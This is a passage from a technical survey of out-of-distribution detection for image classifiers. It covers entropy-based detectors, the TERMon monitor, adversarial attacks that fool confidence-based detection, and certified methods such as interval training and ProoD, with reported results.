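The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides input space into a finite number of regions and is affine within each one. A straight line outwards from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and from there every logit changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes have identical rates, the gap between the fastest-growing logit and the others increases without limit.

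Suppose there are two classes and the margin in the last region is 0.5α − 1. At α = 4, the margin is 1 and the entropy is 0.58 nats. At α = 20, the margin is 9 and the entropy is 0.001 nats. Temperature scaling cannot prevent this, because it divides the margin by a constant, and a larger α still brings the entropy just as low. ODIN's perturbation makes the problem slightly worse by increasing the confidence further.

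The theorem does not apply directly to images because their pixel values are bounded, so Hein and colleagues also tested inputs within the valid range. They multiplied random noise images by a constant until the network was 99.9% confident, then clipped the pixel values back to that range. For networks trained on four datasets, confidence stayed above 95% on 98.7 to 99.9% of the clipped images.

Radial basis function networks, by contrast, compare an input with stored examples and give distant examples little weight. The same paper proves that their predicted probabilities approach equality across all classes far from the training data, so their entropy approaches its maximum.

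### Ambiguous images and strict thresholds

An entropy-based detector also fails if in-distribution images have high predictive entropy. An ambiguous handwritten digit and a letter absent from the training data might both produce the class probabilities (0.5, 0.5), and no entropy threshold could then separate them.

Ambiguous images may be only a small share of the familiar ones, so they have little effect on the AUROC. But they have the highest entropies among familiar images, so they raise the threshold needed to flag only 1% of familiar images. Unfamiliar images with moderately high entropy then fall below the threshold and are not flagged.

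Sateesan and Dushku found that entropy separated CIFAR-10 images from SVHN images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.836, but detected only 2.8% of the SVHN images at a false-positive rate of 1%. At these rates, a system that received 9,900 CIFAR-10 images and 100 SVHN images would flag 99 CIFAR-10 images and about three SVHN images, so about 97% of its alarms would be false.

Their study tested a small hardware monitor called TERMon. It records eight features each time the network classifies an image:

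- the mean and standard deviation of the input;
- the mean activation and the share of zeros after the first convolutional layer;
- the largest activation in the first fully connected layer;
- the confidence, the gap between the top two classes, and the predictive entropy.

For each predicted class, TERMon learns a normal range for every feature, and it flags an image if any feature falls outside its range. Each range has a lower and an upper limit, so unusually low entropy can also trigger a flag. Sateesan and Dushku compared TERMon with a reference detector that computes a Mahalanobis distance from the same eight features.

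| Images | Flagged by TERMon | Flagged by reference detector |
|---|---|---|
| Clean CIFAR-10 | 1.03% | 1% |
| SVHN | 13.6% | 4.9% |
| PGD, successful attacks | 16.1% | 2.5% |
| FGSM, successful attacks | 1.3% | About 1% |

Adding up to 224 more features from the convolutional layers raised the reference detector's rate on SVHN only from 4.9% to 5.4%. Sateesan and Dushku explain that some CIFAR-10 images are hard for the network and produce low confidence and high entropy, much like the house numbers in SVHN. A more accurate network might find fewer CIFAR-10 images hard, which would reduce the overlap with SVHN, but they tested only one network.

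The PGD result seems to come from TERMon's use of separate ranges for each class. When an attack changes the prediction from "cat" to "dog", TERMon checks the cat image's features against the normal ranges for dogs. With one set of ranges for all classes, it flagged only 4.1% of the PGD images. Both attacks had a budget of 8/255. Neither was designed to evade the monitor, so an attacker who knew about it could probably lower the detection rates.

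Weak detection of single images can still be useful if the problem persists. TERMon raises an alarm when it flags at least two of the last three images. If its flags are independent, three house numbers in a row trigger an alarm 5% of the time, compared with 0.03% for three clean images. This would help when a faulty camera or a change of location affects many images in a row, but not when a single unfamiliar image appears.

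*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Epistemic Uncertainty Adversarial Training* (Everett, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) found the same weakness using a version of the AUROC that counts only false-positive rates below 1%, rescaled so that 0.5 is still chance. Confidence scored 0.52 for separating CIFAR-10 from SVHN and 0.50 for separating MNIST digits from Gaussian noise. Disagreement among five networks with dropout scored 0.75 and 0.53, so it was still little better than chance at recognising noise.

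### Making unfamiliar images look familiar

An attacker can make a detector accept an unfamiliar image that it would otherwise flag. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, a small L2 perturbation nearly erased the difference in entropy between MNIST digits and notMNIST letters. The same kind of attack works on much larger networks.

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, attacked SVHN images to raise the confidence of a CIFAR-10 network with 95.0% accuracy. The L∞ budget was 0.01, or about 2.5 levels on the 0 to 255 colour scale. The AUROC for telling the two datasets apart by confidence fell from 0.938 to 0.003, so the network was more confident on almost every attacked SVHN image than on almost every genuine CIFAR-10 image.

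Training a network to be uncertain about unfamiliar images does not by itself prevent this. Outlier exposure, a common training method, trains the network to give every class the same probability on a large collection of unrelated images. It raised the AUROC on natural SVHN images to 0.973, but under attack the AUROC was again close to zero.

Hein and colleagues found a similar pattern with noise. Ordinary CIFAR-10 training gave an average confidence of 82.5% on noise images. Training the network to be uncertain about noise lowered this to 10%, the minimum for ten classes, but an attack with a budget of 0.3, nearly ten times the usual 8/255, raised it to 98.5%. Training on attacked noise images, a method they call ACET, kept confidence under attack at 11.2%. ACET did not improve the network's ability to recognise natural CIFAR-100 images, for which the AUROC was 0.856 before and 0.852 after.

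Everett and colleagues targeted disagreement among ensemble members instead of confidence, using a single-step attack with a budget of up to 0.02. The attack reduced their ordinary ensemble's strict AUROC on SVHN from 0.75 to 0.57. They also trained an ensemble to resist this attack, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 5%. This ensemble scored 0.68 on natural SVHN images and 0.84 on attacked ones.

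The training method may explain why the attack, surprisingly, makes detection easier. The networks learn to disagree more after this kind of step, in proportion to its size, so the step that should have lowered disagreement probably raised it. An attack with several steps could correct its direction along the way, but Everett and colleagues leave such attacks to future work.

ACET's measured robustness can depend heavily on the attack and the training run. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained a version on natural images and measured an AUROC of 0.880 on attacked SVHN images. Meinke and colleagues later retrained ACET with a different network, ran their own attacks at the same budget, and measured an AUROC of 0.046. They note that ACET's training gives inconsistent results and sometimes produces almost no robustness.

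### Certified limits on confidence

A certificate avoids this problem by proving an upper limit on confidence for every perturbation within the budget, including ones that no attack has found. It also implies a lower limit on entropy, since entropy is at least −log p_max. For example, Bitterwolf and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network cannot give any class a probability above 22.7% for one photograph of a chimpanzee under any perturbation within a budget of 0.01, so the entropy must stay above 1.48 nats.

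Interval bound propagation computes limits on a classifier's logits. It starts with the range of values each pixel can take and works out the range of every unit, layer by layer, up to the logits. For example, if a unit computes 2a − b, where a is within 0.01 of 0.5 and b is within 0.01 of 0.3, its value must lie between 0.67 and 0.73.

The ranges can be much wider than necessary because the method ignores dependencies between units. Suppose one unit computes a, which can vary by 0.01 in either direction, and another computes −a. Their sum is always zero, but the method allows it to vary by 0.02 in either direction. Such errors accumulate in deep networks, so Bitterwolf and colleagues used fairly shallow ones and trained them to keep the upper bounds on confidence low for unfamiliar images.

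The method's effect on accuracy depended on how much the unfamiliar images differed from the training images. For a network trained on SVHN, the method guaranteed an AUROC of at least 0.981 against CIFAR-10 images attacked with a perturbation budget of 0.03. The network's accuracy was 96.3%, compared with 95.5% under ordinary training.

CIFAR-10 was harder, partly because the unfamiliar training images included some from CIFAR-10's own classes. Applying the limits to every unfamiliar training image guaranteed an AUROC of at least 0.542 on CIFAR-100, but lowered the AUROC on natural CIFAR-100 images from 0.843 to 0.700. Applying them only to the easiest 80% gave an AUROC of 0.856 on natural images, but reduced the guarantee to 0.423, which is worse than chance.

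Meinke and colleagues reduced the cost by using two networks. An ordinary deep classifier produces class probabilities f_k, and a small certified network estimates the probability q that the image is familiar. Their method, ProoD, combines the two:

p_k = q · f_k + (1 − q)/K

If q is low, the output is close to uniform even if an attack has made the classifier completely confident. With ten classes, if no perturbation within the budget can raise q above 0.2, the highest possible confidence is 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28, and the entropy is at least 2.17 nats out of a maximum of 2.30. A constraint on the small network's last layer also makes the output approach uniform far from the training data, which avoids the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues proved for ordinary ReLU networks.

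The table compares CIFAR-10 models on SVHN at a budget of 0.01. "Interval training" is Bitterwolf and colleagues' method with limits on the easiest 80% of images, and it uses a different network design.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, natural | AUROC, attacked | AUROC, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.0% | 0.938 | 0.003 | 0 |
| ACET | 93.4% | 0.993 | 0.046 | 0 |
| Interval training | 87.4% | 0.908 | 0.768 | 0.434 |
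| ProoD | 95.0% | 0.983 | 0.541 | 0.533 |

ProoD lost only 0.02 percentage points of accuracy compared with ordinary training. The certified network takes up 11 megabytes, less than a third of the classifier's size. The method also needs suitable out-of-distribution training images, and it does not protect in-distribution images from attacks that change their predicted class.

The guaranteed AUROC of 0.533 is barely better than chance, and a tighter proof could raise it to at most 0.541, the AUROC measured under attack. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, the guarantee on SVHN was only 0.197. The guarantee was higher for a network that recognises nine types of animal in larger photographs, at 0.575 on flowers and 0.674 on aircraft. Meinke and colleagues report that no method at the time could usefully limit the share of attacked unfamiliar images that pass a working threshold.

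A certified limit on false positives is easier to maintain, but it does not ensure that a detector detects any unfamiliar inputs. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tests WARDEN, a detector that has such a limit and updates itself as it encounters unfamiliar inputs. The attack moves each unfamiliar input's features partway towards those of the nearest familiar example.

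| Share of the distance moved | False-positive rate | Unfamiliar inputs detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.8% | 61.5% |
| 25% | 4.9% | 21.6% |
| 50% | 4.5% | 4.1% |
| 75% | 4.5% | 0.4% |

Detection fell almost to zero, although the certificate remained valid throughout and the false-positive rate fell slightly. Because the attack changes the features directly, it does not show how much an attacker would need to change the original input.
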